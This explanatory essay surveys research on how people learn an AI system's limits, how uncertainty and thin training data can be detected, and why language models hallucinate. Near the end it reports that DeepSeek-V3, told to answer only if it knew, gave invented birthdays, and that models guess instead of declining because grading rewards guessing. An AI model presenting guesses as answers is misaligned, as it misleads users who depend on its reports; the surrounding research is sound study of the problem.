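Experiments show that people can learn a limit if it is simple and they see every error. In a 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues had people play a game set on an assembly line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the correct answer for no reward. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

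In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out about halfway through that color was irrelevant. Players did worse when the errors followed two rules, such as "red squares or small circles", and when the objects had more features.

Players had more trouble learning errors that followed a rule only loosely, especially when Marvin also failed on objects outside the rule. When it failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the rule, and never on others, the share of players making the best choice still climbed toward 100%. When it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, that share stayed near 50%. The pay may explain part of this, since accepting Marvin's verdict outside the rule then earned only 1 cent on average, so players had little reason to do it. The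 researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Still, they make a reasonable case that developers should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate model if users can predict its errors.

People doing a real task missed a pattern that was nearly as simple. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. A simulated assistant gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. In one group, half of its errors were stalls that it labeled as flowing, and half were the reverse. In another, nine out of ten errors were stalls labeled as flowing, and in a third, nine out of ten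 were the reverse.

The players judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the right answer after each one, so they saw ten of its errors. After 40 more videos without feedback, the researchers asked them which kind of error was more common. In the two groups where one kind was more common, 33 people answered. Of these, 21 thought the two kinds were equally common, 9 named the right one and 3 named the wrong one. Across all groups, 72% were unsure or said they did not know what types of errors the assistant made.

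Knowing the pattern would have helped these players. When the assistant tended to miss stalls, its verdict of "flowing" was wrong in 9 of 28 videos, while its verdict of "stalled" was wrong in only 1 of 12. But nobody had told them to look for a pattern, as onboarding might, and they had to keep count of two kinds of mistake while doing a difficult visual task, whereas Marvin's players had nothing else to think about.

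Some Stall Catchers players benefited from the pattern without noticing it. On their own, players recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so they found it easier to overrule a false alarm than to catch a missed stall. Players of middling skill improved from 70% to 80% with the assistant that raised false alarms, although that group had only eight people. Players at that level did not improve by a statistically significant amount with the other two versions. An AI system can evidently complement its users' abilities even if they misunderstand where it fails.

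Feedback also affected how players rated the assistant's performance. Their average rating was 2.45 out of 5 after the round with feedback and rose to 3.32 after the round without it, although the assistant was still right 75% of the time. Most people at work get little feedback on individual decisions, so they may well form the more favorable impression.

### What people conclude from a few errors

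People who fail to learn where a system errs may still come to trust it less everywhere. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, asked people to judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants saw each answer with a confidence score, decided whether it was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. The scores were normally a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. But for some participants, the system got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with confidence scores of at least 70%.

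Participants who saw wrong answers with high confidence scores bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who never saw such errors, and they judged 78% of answers correctly rather than 89%. Right answers with very low scores reduced bets less, but reduced earnings almost as much. Participants earned 5.2 cents per question without any misleading scores, 4.2 cents after the underconfident answers and 4.0 cents after the overconfident ones.

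The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows how participants did on the last 20 questions, which came more than 20 questions after the errors had stopped.

| Confident errors seen | Average bet | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

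A single error had no statistically significant effect on participants' bets, but three or more lowered them for the rest of the game. Because the errors had no common subject, participants could not learn from them where the system fails, and only became warier. By the end, those who had seen five errors were judging 90% of answers correctly but still bet less than those who had seen none.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system. But participants were betting on their own verdicts, so a low bet may also mean that they doubted their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their caution was also reasonable, because someone who has just seen five confident errors in a row cannot know that the errors have stopped.

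*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. One recent exception is an experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains to larger ones with branches. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

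The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected easy errors to put people off more, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. In an exploratory analysis, five errors on easy diagrams did lower the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

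We cannot tell from these averages whether participants learned the tool's limit. Anyone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid little on those and a lot on complex ones, and the low and high bids would largely cancel out. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool whose strengths and weaknesses are very unlike a person's, as long as they can predict them. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation, even though a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation.

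Language models are much harder to predict than calculators because people use them for many different things. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer about a model's other abilities after seeing it get a question right or wrong. They collected 19,000 such inferences across 79 tasks from two benchmarks. The inferences were consistent enough for software to predict, but they were a poor match for how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

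A likely reason is that people who see a strong answer to one question trust the model with others that it cannot handle, while a weak model gives them less reason for confidence. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the result may not apply to current models. But people could make the same mistake with any model that fails at tasks they would expect a person with its other abilities to manage.

### Uneven competence in current systems

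The newest systems are much more capable but still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Someone who had only watched the agents monitor training runs would have had little reason to expect a 75% failure rate on serving code. Even a researcher who knows both figures cannot tell which attempts at serving code will succeed.

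Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute such unevenness to a shortage of training data and tests for certain abilities. They argue that people often write down what they conclude but rarely how they monitor their own work, change strategy or notice that something is wrong. Models trained on this writing therefore learn these skills poorly, and developers can miss the weakness because their benchmarks seldom test for it.

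For example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models from late 2025, to write an app for practicing simple chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but most often the app failed because it contained impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would check that the endgames worked. The researchers expect newer models to fix this particular fault. They argue that a user who judges a model by human standards would look for errors in the difficult code and miss the ones in the chess.

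### When an update changes the limits

Users' knowledge of a system applies to the version they used. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which updating to a more accurate model could make people and AI together perform worse, because the new model made errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the old version of a system is right on 80 of 100 cases and its user knows exactly which ones. The user accepts those 80 answers and does the other 20 cases by hand. An update raises accuracy to 90%, but the new version is right on only 72 of the original 80, plus 18 of the other 20. If the user carries on as before, 8 of the 80 accepted answers are now wrong, which is overreliance, and the user is still doing 18 cases by hand that the system could handle, which is underreliance.

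Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 72 out of 80 here, or 90%. They recommend that developers train updates to avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system, even if this somewhat lowers overall accuracy. In the example, an update that was right on the original 80 cases and only 5 others would be less accurate, at 85%, but the user could safely keep accepting the same answers.

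Gans examines the opposite problem, assuming that updates never make the system worse at anything. Cautious users can still lose out because they give the system only the tasks they believe are safe, so they never see that it has improved on others. Gans calls this an "abstention trap", in which the user abstains rather than the system. An improvement close to users' usual tasks may lead them to try a little more, but they may never discover a more distant one.

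What users learn about an AI system's limits can go out of date within months. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who gave up on using the agents for the shorter tasks in March would have missed this doubling, and by October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

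### Would better models make the problem disappear?

If systems keep improving at this rate, users may eventually not need to know the systems' limits. Gans's model partly supports this objection. Adding known points never increases the error on any task, and once the points are dense enough, using the system without seeing its gaps becomes worthwhile. On the bridge, doubling the supports shrinks the longest spans to 4 meters. No task then has an expected error above 1, so the user with *q* = 1 gains nothing from seeing the gaps. When the points lie at random, some long gaps always remain, but avoiding them is worth less and less as points are added.

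That reasoning assumes people keep doing the same work with the better system. In the model, the payoffs depend on λ multiplied by *q*. If the density of known points doubles but people also move to work where errors do twice as much harm, *q* halves and the payoffs stay the same. On the bridge, blind use would again yield −0.13 per task, and seeing every error would yield 0.24.

Mineault and colleagues measure the length of the tasks coding agents can complete by how long a person would need. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task completed half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the length completed 80% of the time remained about a fifth of that. Someone who gave Mythos only four-minute tasks would rarely see it fail, so the objection is right for them. But someone who gave it 16-hour tasks would see it fail half the time, as GPT-4's users did with four-minute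 tasks, and would lose far more work each time.

Better systems also make limits harder to learn from experience, because errors become rarer. The Stall Catchers players saw ten errors in 40 videos, and most still missed the pattern. With a system that is right 99% of the time, a user would have to check about a thousand answers to see ten errors. Few users will do that, but a developer with a large set of test cases can do it routinely.

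## How can thin training be detected and described to users?

Testing exposes a weakness only if the test set includes examples of it. A set without photographs of cardinals in winter will never show that the bird program gets them wrong. Developers can also check the training data for inputs it barely covers. Counting the pictures of each species reveals the shortage for the rare bird, but not for cardinals in winter unless somebody has recorded the season of each photograph. Researchers have therefore built methods that flag unfamiliar inputs even if nobody thought of the gap in advance. Some measure how far an input is from the training examples, and others measure how much the predictions of separately trained models differ on it.

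### Distance from the training examples

Before a neural network labels a picture, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers. This list is the network's internal representation of the picture. It works like a position in space, with pictures that the network treats alike lying close together. Developers can use these positions to check whether a new photograph is unfamiliar:

1. They run the training pictures through the network and record where each one lands.
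2. They summarize the positions, for example by finding the center of each species or by fitting a bell-shaped cloud to its pictures.
3. They run the new photograph through the network and measure its distance to the nearest center, or the density of the clouds at the point where it lands.
4. They flag the photograph if the distance is too large or the density too low, compared with ordinary photographs that they kept out of training.

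*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes one from 2020 that uses distances to centers and one from 2023 that uses densities. The density method also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and probability spread over several labels indicates aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an apple should land far from every cloud of birds, while a blurred bird may land among other blurred birds, with its probability divided between several species.

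These methods take little compute, since they need only one network and one pass through it, but they depend on what the network has learned to represent. If twelve pictures were too few to teach it the marking that distinguishes the rare bird, the rare bird will land in the cloud of its common relative and look familiar. The winter cardinal could be a worse case, because season separated the two species perfectly in the training data. The network may have learned to sort them by snow, which would put the cardinal in the middle of the wrong cloud.

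Some methods limit how much the network can squeeze distances between inputs, to keep very different inputs far apart. Gillis and Trappenberg report that one of them, SNGP, detects unfamiliar inputs as well as methods that need much more computation. They also caution that the reliability of single-network methods depends on the network's design and training. Preserving distances will not help much with a rare bird that differs from its relative only by a thin bar on the wing, because pictures of the two birds were never far apart.

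### Disagreement between models

The more compute-intensive method is to train several networks on the same pictures, each from a different random starting point, and compare their answers. On a species with thousands of pictures, the networks should agree. With only a dozen pictures, many different answers fit the data, and the starting point can determine which one a network gives. Researchers call such a group a deep ensemble, and it commonly has five networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the standard by which the field judges other methods, although the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

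To measure the disagreement, researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives a probability *p* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the entropy in bits is

*H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average prediction, and it has two parts:

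H[*y* | *x*] = E[H[*y* | *x*, θ]] + I[*y*; θ | *x*]

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, and θ stands for one model's learned parameters. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average of the models' entropies, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second term, the epistemic part, is large when the models disagree and vanishes when they agree, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains.

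Suppose two models estimate the probability that a photograph shows the common species.

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first row, both models give a probability of 50%, as they might for a blurred picture, so the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, one model gives 100% and the other 0%, so the full bit is epistemic. The third row is a mixture of the two. A user who saw only the average would see 50% in all three cases, which is the loss of information that the Future of Life Institute complained about.

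The last row shows how the method fails. If the photograph is of the rare bird and both models classify it as the common one, the epistemic part is zero even though both are wrong. Ensembles detect a training gap when it makes the models' predictions differ, so they miss a gap that leads every model to the same mistake. The winter cardinal may well be an example, because all the models learned from the same snowy pictures of the other species.

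The first row can also mislead. Two models might both output 50% because the picture is ambiguous, or because neither has seen anything like it. Either case counts as aleatoric under the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work showing that this measure of epistemic uncertainty does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. It also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimates become almost random when the cases are ambiguous.

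Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split a modeling convention rather than a property of the data. The same uncertainty can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the information it receives. For example, a bird in a blurred photograph may be impossible to identify from the image alone but easy to identify with a recording of its song. Even so, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the measure has worked well in practice for detecting unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications. It seems best to treat a high epistemic score as a good reason to doubt the model's output, and a low score as only weak evidence that the output is reliable.

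Five networks also take five times as much computing as one. Developers can reduce this by letting the networks share most of their parameters, but then they may also share their mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the networks in one popular design were nearly identical, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the training data settled the question.

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any model. Instead of naming one species, the program gives a list that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over all photographs, provided that new ones resemble those used to set it up. Like good calibration, it can therefore hide repeated failures on a rare species.

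A density score or a disagreement of half a bit would mean little to most users, so developers need to translate such numbers into something like "few of the training pictures resemble this one" or "other versions of this program disagree".

### How often a fact appears in the training text

Training a large language model five times to find its gaps would be extremely expensive. Researchers have often instead counted how many documents in the training text mention a given fact. Most things people write about appear rarely. *LMEnt* (2025) reports about 4.3 million people, places and other entities with at least one hyperlink in a training collection of 3.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About three-quarters had ten links or fewer, and only 0.3% had more than a thousand.

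*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of how thin training affects a model's answers. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested models including BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022 that is now obsolete. Its accuracy was 25% on trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

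Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure facts are harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The team also trained a smaller model twice, once on the full collection and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full collection already did poorly on those.

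The counts were rough. The researchers read 300 supposedly relevant documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some of it. Collecting more text from the web also looked unpromising, because facts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in others.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) ran a cleaner test with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire initial training text is public. For each question, they searched 97 million documents for the answer and had another language model check that the passage answered the question. This check removed some accidental matches, such as a text about Icelandic musicians that mentioned Rihanna, the recorded answer to a question asking who a Justin Bieber song was about.

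A mid-sized nanochat model was right about 1% of the time when the answer was not in its training text. Its accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. But having the answer in the training text was often not enough, especially for small models. On one test set, the larger models correctly answered only 20% to 25% of such questions, and the smallest models under 1%.

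### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

The strongest models now store far more, which changes what a gap in their knowledge is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the opposite direction. For instance, one question might ask where Oasis played its first show, and another which band played its first show at that club.

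GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without written reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The table uses Gemini 3 Pro's results to compare facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Of those, known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
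| Of those, known with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model could recall about 60% of all the rare facts without reasoning. If it had stored rare facts as completely as popular ones but recalled them no better, that figure would have risen only to 63%. So most of the gap between rare and popular facts came from trouble recalling facts the model had stored. Page visits only approximate how often a fact appears in training, and the text before a fact may sometimes make it easier to guess, although the researchers screened out facts that looked guessable. Still, the gap in recall is about four times the gap in storage, and a few lucky guesses are unlikely to explain that.

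It would be useful to tell users that Gemini 3 Pro often fails to recall obscure facts at first and does better if allowed to reason. Telling them that it "was not trained on obscure facts" would be misleading. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse. When the researchers offered several answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder.

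These results also weaken a 2022 forecast by Kandpal and colleagues that models might need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well. The two studies used different questions and defined rarity differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but storing rare facts clearly took far fewer parameters than the forecast implied.

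### Knowledge cutoffs and low-resource languages

Some gaps are easier to describe because they have a clear boundary. A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends, and a developer can state it in a few words. One question in NanoKnow is who won last year's NCAA women's basketball tournament. The recorded answer is South Carolina, but the correct answer depends on when somebody asks, so a model that is never updated can't keep answering correctly. Calderon and colleagues left such changeable facts out of their test, so their high figures for stored knowledge don't cover recent events.

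A model has probably read less about the last months before its training cutoff than about earlier ones, because people keep writing about an event for years. The stated cutoff date can therefore make the model seem more up to date than it is. Users also have to realize that the cutoff affects their question. Someone asking about last night's match will know that it does, but someone asking for the recommended dose of a drug may not know that the advice changed a month ago.

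A model that can search the web may find the newer information, which narrows this kind of gap but does not always close it. NanoKnow tested small models called nanochat. Giving the larger ones a passage with the answer raised their accuracy on one set of questions from between 20% and 25% to about 50%, but they still did better when the answer had also been in their training text.

Low-resource languages, which have little digital text, are another gap. Users know what language they are writing in, so they can tell at once that they are affected, but it is harder to work out what the model lacks. A fact about a village in Senegal may appear only in Wolof, and a model trained on little Wolof may not have learned it. The date of the French Revolution, however, is bound to appear many times in the training text, so a model that gets it wrong in Wolof has probably failed to recall it or to understand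 the question.

Research on English gives some reason to expect failures of that second type. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B, a 2023 model, was more accurate when its training text often contained the particular name used in the question, and also when the text often mentioned the thing itself. Asking in another language changes nearly every word of the question, not just one name. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, only in English, so their study does not show how well facts carry over from one language to another.

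### Tracing an answer to the training text

Another approach is to show users the training text behind an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced for a family of open language models called OLMo, does this by matching words. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
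3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and answer.

The tool can search the 3.2 billion documents in the training data in about four and a half seconds because it uses an index sorted in advance. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can click on the highlighted words, read the documents that contain them, and often visit the original web page.

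That can help users check a fact, but it is much less useful for finding a gap, because a match shows only that somebody wrote those words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. A training document might quote a false claim to refute it, and the tool would still find the match.

A missing match is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact from differently worded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) illustrates this problem with computer code, where renaming variables breaks up the matching passages without changing what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15. A user who took the lack of highlights as a sign of thin training would often be wrong.

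To show that a training example caused an answer, one would have to retrain the model without it. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, give the definition that researchers try to approximate:

influence of example *j* on case *z* = error on *z* after retraining without *j* − error on *z* now

A positive value means that the example helped. Retraining a large model for every example is impractical, so researchers estimate the result. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) combined such estimates with text search to investigate why models say they are confident. For OLMo2-13B, the influential examples often expressed confidence but shared no wording with the question. This suggests that the model had partly learned how confident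 people sound, which is a reason for caution about a model's own reports of what it knows.

### What people make of information about training data

Most users never see information about a system's training data. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who built or used AI systems in fields such as health care and human resources. Of the four users, two who worked with human resources chatbots did not know what data their systems had been trained on. A doctor was curious about the training data but called looking into it a luxury that takes time. He or she said that seeing similar cases from the data could help in judging how far to trust a prediction. Research has not given users much help either. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most surveys of explainable AI concentrate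 on predictions and only a few cover data.

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) is an exception. Anik and Bunt designed a set of questions and answers that told people how developers had collected the training data, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. They improved the design through 17 interviews, then showed it to 27 people, some of them experts in machine learning and some with no technical background.

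Each participant considered four imaginary systems. Two of them, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognized facial expressions, came with explanations that revealed small samples, an uneven mix of people and known faults. The data looked fairly balanced for the other two, one that handled university admissions and one that recognized speakers by voice. On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with faulty data.

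People mostly seem to have read the explanation and reacted to its content. Of the 27 people interviewed, 22 said the content had affected their trust. Two-thirds found the demographic breakdown the most influential part. One person said an applicant from India, seeing that only 1% of the admissions data came from Indians, might suspect the system had not learned to judge people like them. Some of the experts feared such information would confuse people without training in machine learning, but people without that training reported little difficulty.

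It is less clear that the explanations made people's trust more accurate. The systems were imaginary, so there was no real error rate to compare with people's trust. The same two systems always had the faulty data, and people may distrust software that helps decide who goes to jail regardless of its data. The study had no group without explanations, and participants had no decision to make. Five people said they trusted the systems more just because an explanation existed, which would be a bad reason if the explanation described poor data. Anik and Bunt later wrote a position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), about the harm such explanations might do.

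A description of data can serve purposes other than showing where training is thin. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard built around a simple model that predicted diabetes risk with 91% accuracy. One panel showed how a patient's blood sugar, weight and other measurements compared with those of all the patients in the records. Other panels listed the factors that had raised the prediction or suggested ways to lower the risk.

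The researchers interviewed 11 health workers, then tested an improved version with 45 health workers and 51 people with diabetes. Both groups relied heavily on the panel that compared the patient with the records. Among the health workers, 78% called this panel always useful, and 67% said the same of the panel of risk factors. The difference in trust was smaller, as 69% said they would always trust the comparison panel and 64% said so of the risk-factor panel.

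In principle, such a panel could reveal a training gap, because the model has few similar examples for a patient whose measurements lie far from most of the records. But the panel's colors showed whether a measurement was medically dangerous, and participants used them to judge the patient's health. When asked to compare a patient with others, only 33 of the 45 health workers and 33 of the 51 patients answered correctly, the worst result among the four kinds of task. One person in the earlier interviews asked what the peak of a chart meant. The peak is where most of the training records lie, so it could have shown users which kinds of patients the model was trained on most.

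Charts that show one measurement at a time would miss some gaps even if everybody understood them. The records might include many young people and many people with very high blood sugar, but hardly any young people with very high blood sugar. Such a patient would look ordinary on the age chart and would not stand out much on the blood sugar chart. The summaries of training data that some laws now require may miss the same kind of gap.

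Users can sometimes repair a system's training data as well as read about it. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, gave 74 health workers ten minutes to improve the training data of another diabetes model. The data came only from women, included far more healthy people than diabetics, and had many measurements recorded as zero. Of the participants who could choose which measurements and ranges to keep, 84% made the model more accurate, compared with 67% of those who could only approve automatic corrections. Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Some faults could not be fixed, since choosing ranges does not add men to data collected only from women.

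### Does thin training mean poor performance?

Thin training data is a reasonable first guide to where a system will make mistakes, but a system can also do well where its data is thin and badly where its data is plentiful. Some of Anik and Bunt's participants used the data to predict mistakes. One said the admissions system's errors would be easy to predict, since most of the applicants in its data came from Canada. Gans's model uses a similar assumption, that errors grow with distance from what the system already knows, and Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment supports it.

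A gap in training doesn't always cause errors. If the rare bird had a bright blue beak that no other species shares, twelve pictures might be plenty. The model that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored 94.5% of its rare facts. Models can also work out some answers they never stored. When allowed to reason, the reasoning models in that study correctly answered questions about a small share of the facts they had failed to reproduce from the original text.

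Large amounts of data don't guarantee good answers. More pictures do not help with a blurred bird, and a thousand mislabeled ones will teach the program the wrong name. GPT-5 had stored the facts behind the reverse questions it missed. A model may also have learned a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text of OLMo-2-13B. A model can therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one that appeared more often in its training text. Such a model would do well on most pairs without having learned any areas. It would probably choose Switzerland over Chad, which is about 30 times the size, and adding more text about Switzerland would only strengthen the mistake.

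A description of the training data is best used to decide where to test the system. Once developers have run the test, users need the result more than the number of training examples. For example, "This program correctly names 40% of photographs of this species" is more useful than "This program learned from twelve photographs of this species".

When training examples are scarce, test examples usually are too. Suppose the developers had 15 photographs of the rare bird and set three aside for testing. If the program names two of the three correctly, its true accuracy on the species could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, by the usual 95% standard. If it also gets two-thirds right on a thousand test photographs of the common relative, the range is only about six percentage points wide. A user who hears only that the program was right two times out of three on both birds would think it handles them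 equally well. Reporting the number of test photographs would show the user that the developers don't really know how well it handles the rare one.

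## Can a language model tell users when it lacks the knowledge to answer?

Developers can test a bird-identification program on each species, but they can't test a language model on every topic, because people ask it about almost anything. It would therefore help if the model could warn users when it doesn't have the answer to a question. Often it gives a plausible but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers fined $5,000 because their legal research cited nonexistent cases.

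Telling a model to answer only if it knows isn't enough to stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave that instruction to DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, and asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates (July 3, June 15 and January 1), none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

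### Three causes of a wrong answer

One possible cause is that the model never learned the fact. A person's birthday, for example, may appear in a single obituary or nowhere on the web. More training text or a search could supply it.

A model may also fail to recall or properly use something it has learned. For example, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recalled obscure Wikipedia facts more often when it could reason first. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models receive words in chunks such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that probably had similar training data, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1.

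Neither cause explains why a model gives a wrong answer when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues say models do this because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. The three causes often combine. For example, DeepSeek-V3 may have failed to learn Kalai's birthday because the date was rare in its training text, and may have given a date anyway because guessing had raised its test scores.

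Users can rarely tell from the answer alone which of these causes applies, although the remedies differ. Letting a model reason for longer will not produce a birthday that was missing from its training text, and a search engine will not help much with counting letters. A model may also have learned something false from its training text, in which case it has no basis for expressing doubt.

### Facts that appear only once

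Kalai and colleagues use statistics to explain why a language model can be expected to make some errors even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training.

The argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. Any base model can sort this pile: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and reject it otherwise. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, the sorting will go badly, and the model will also write false birthdays. Roughly,

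share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

If sorting fails on 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false. The exact version subtracts two corrections from this figure. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The second, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is and is usually small after pretraining.

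Researchers can use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will lack when those facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20 of the first 100 birds you see belong to species you have seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday never appears. A well-calibrated base model can only guess the answers to those questions, and almost all of its guesses will be wrong.

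The full result for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

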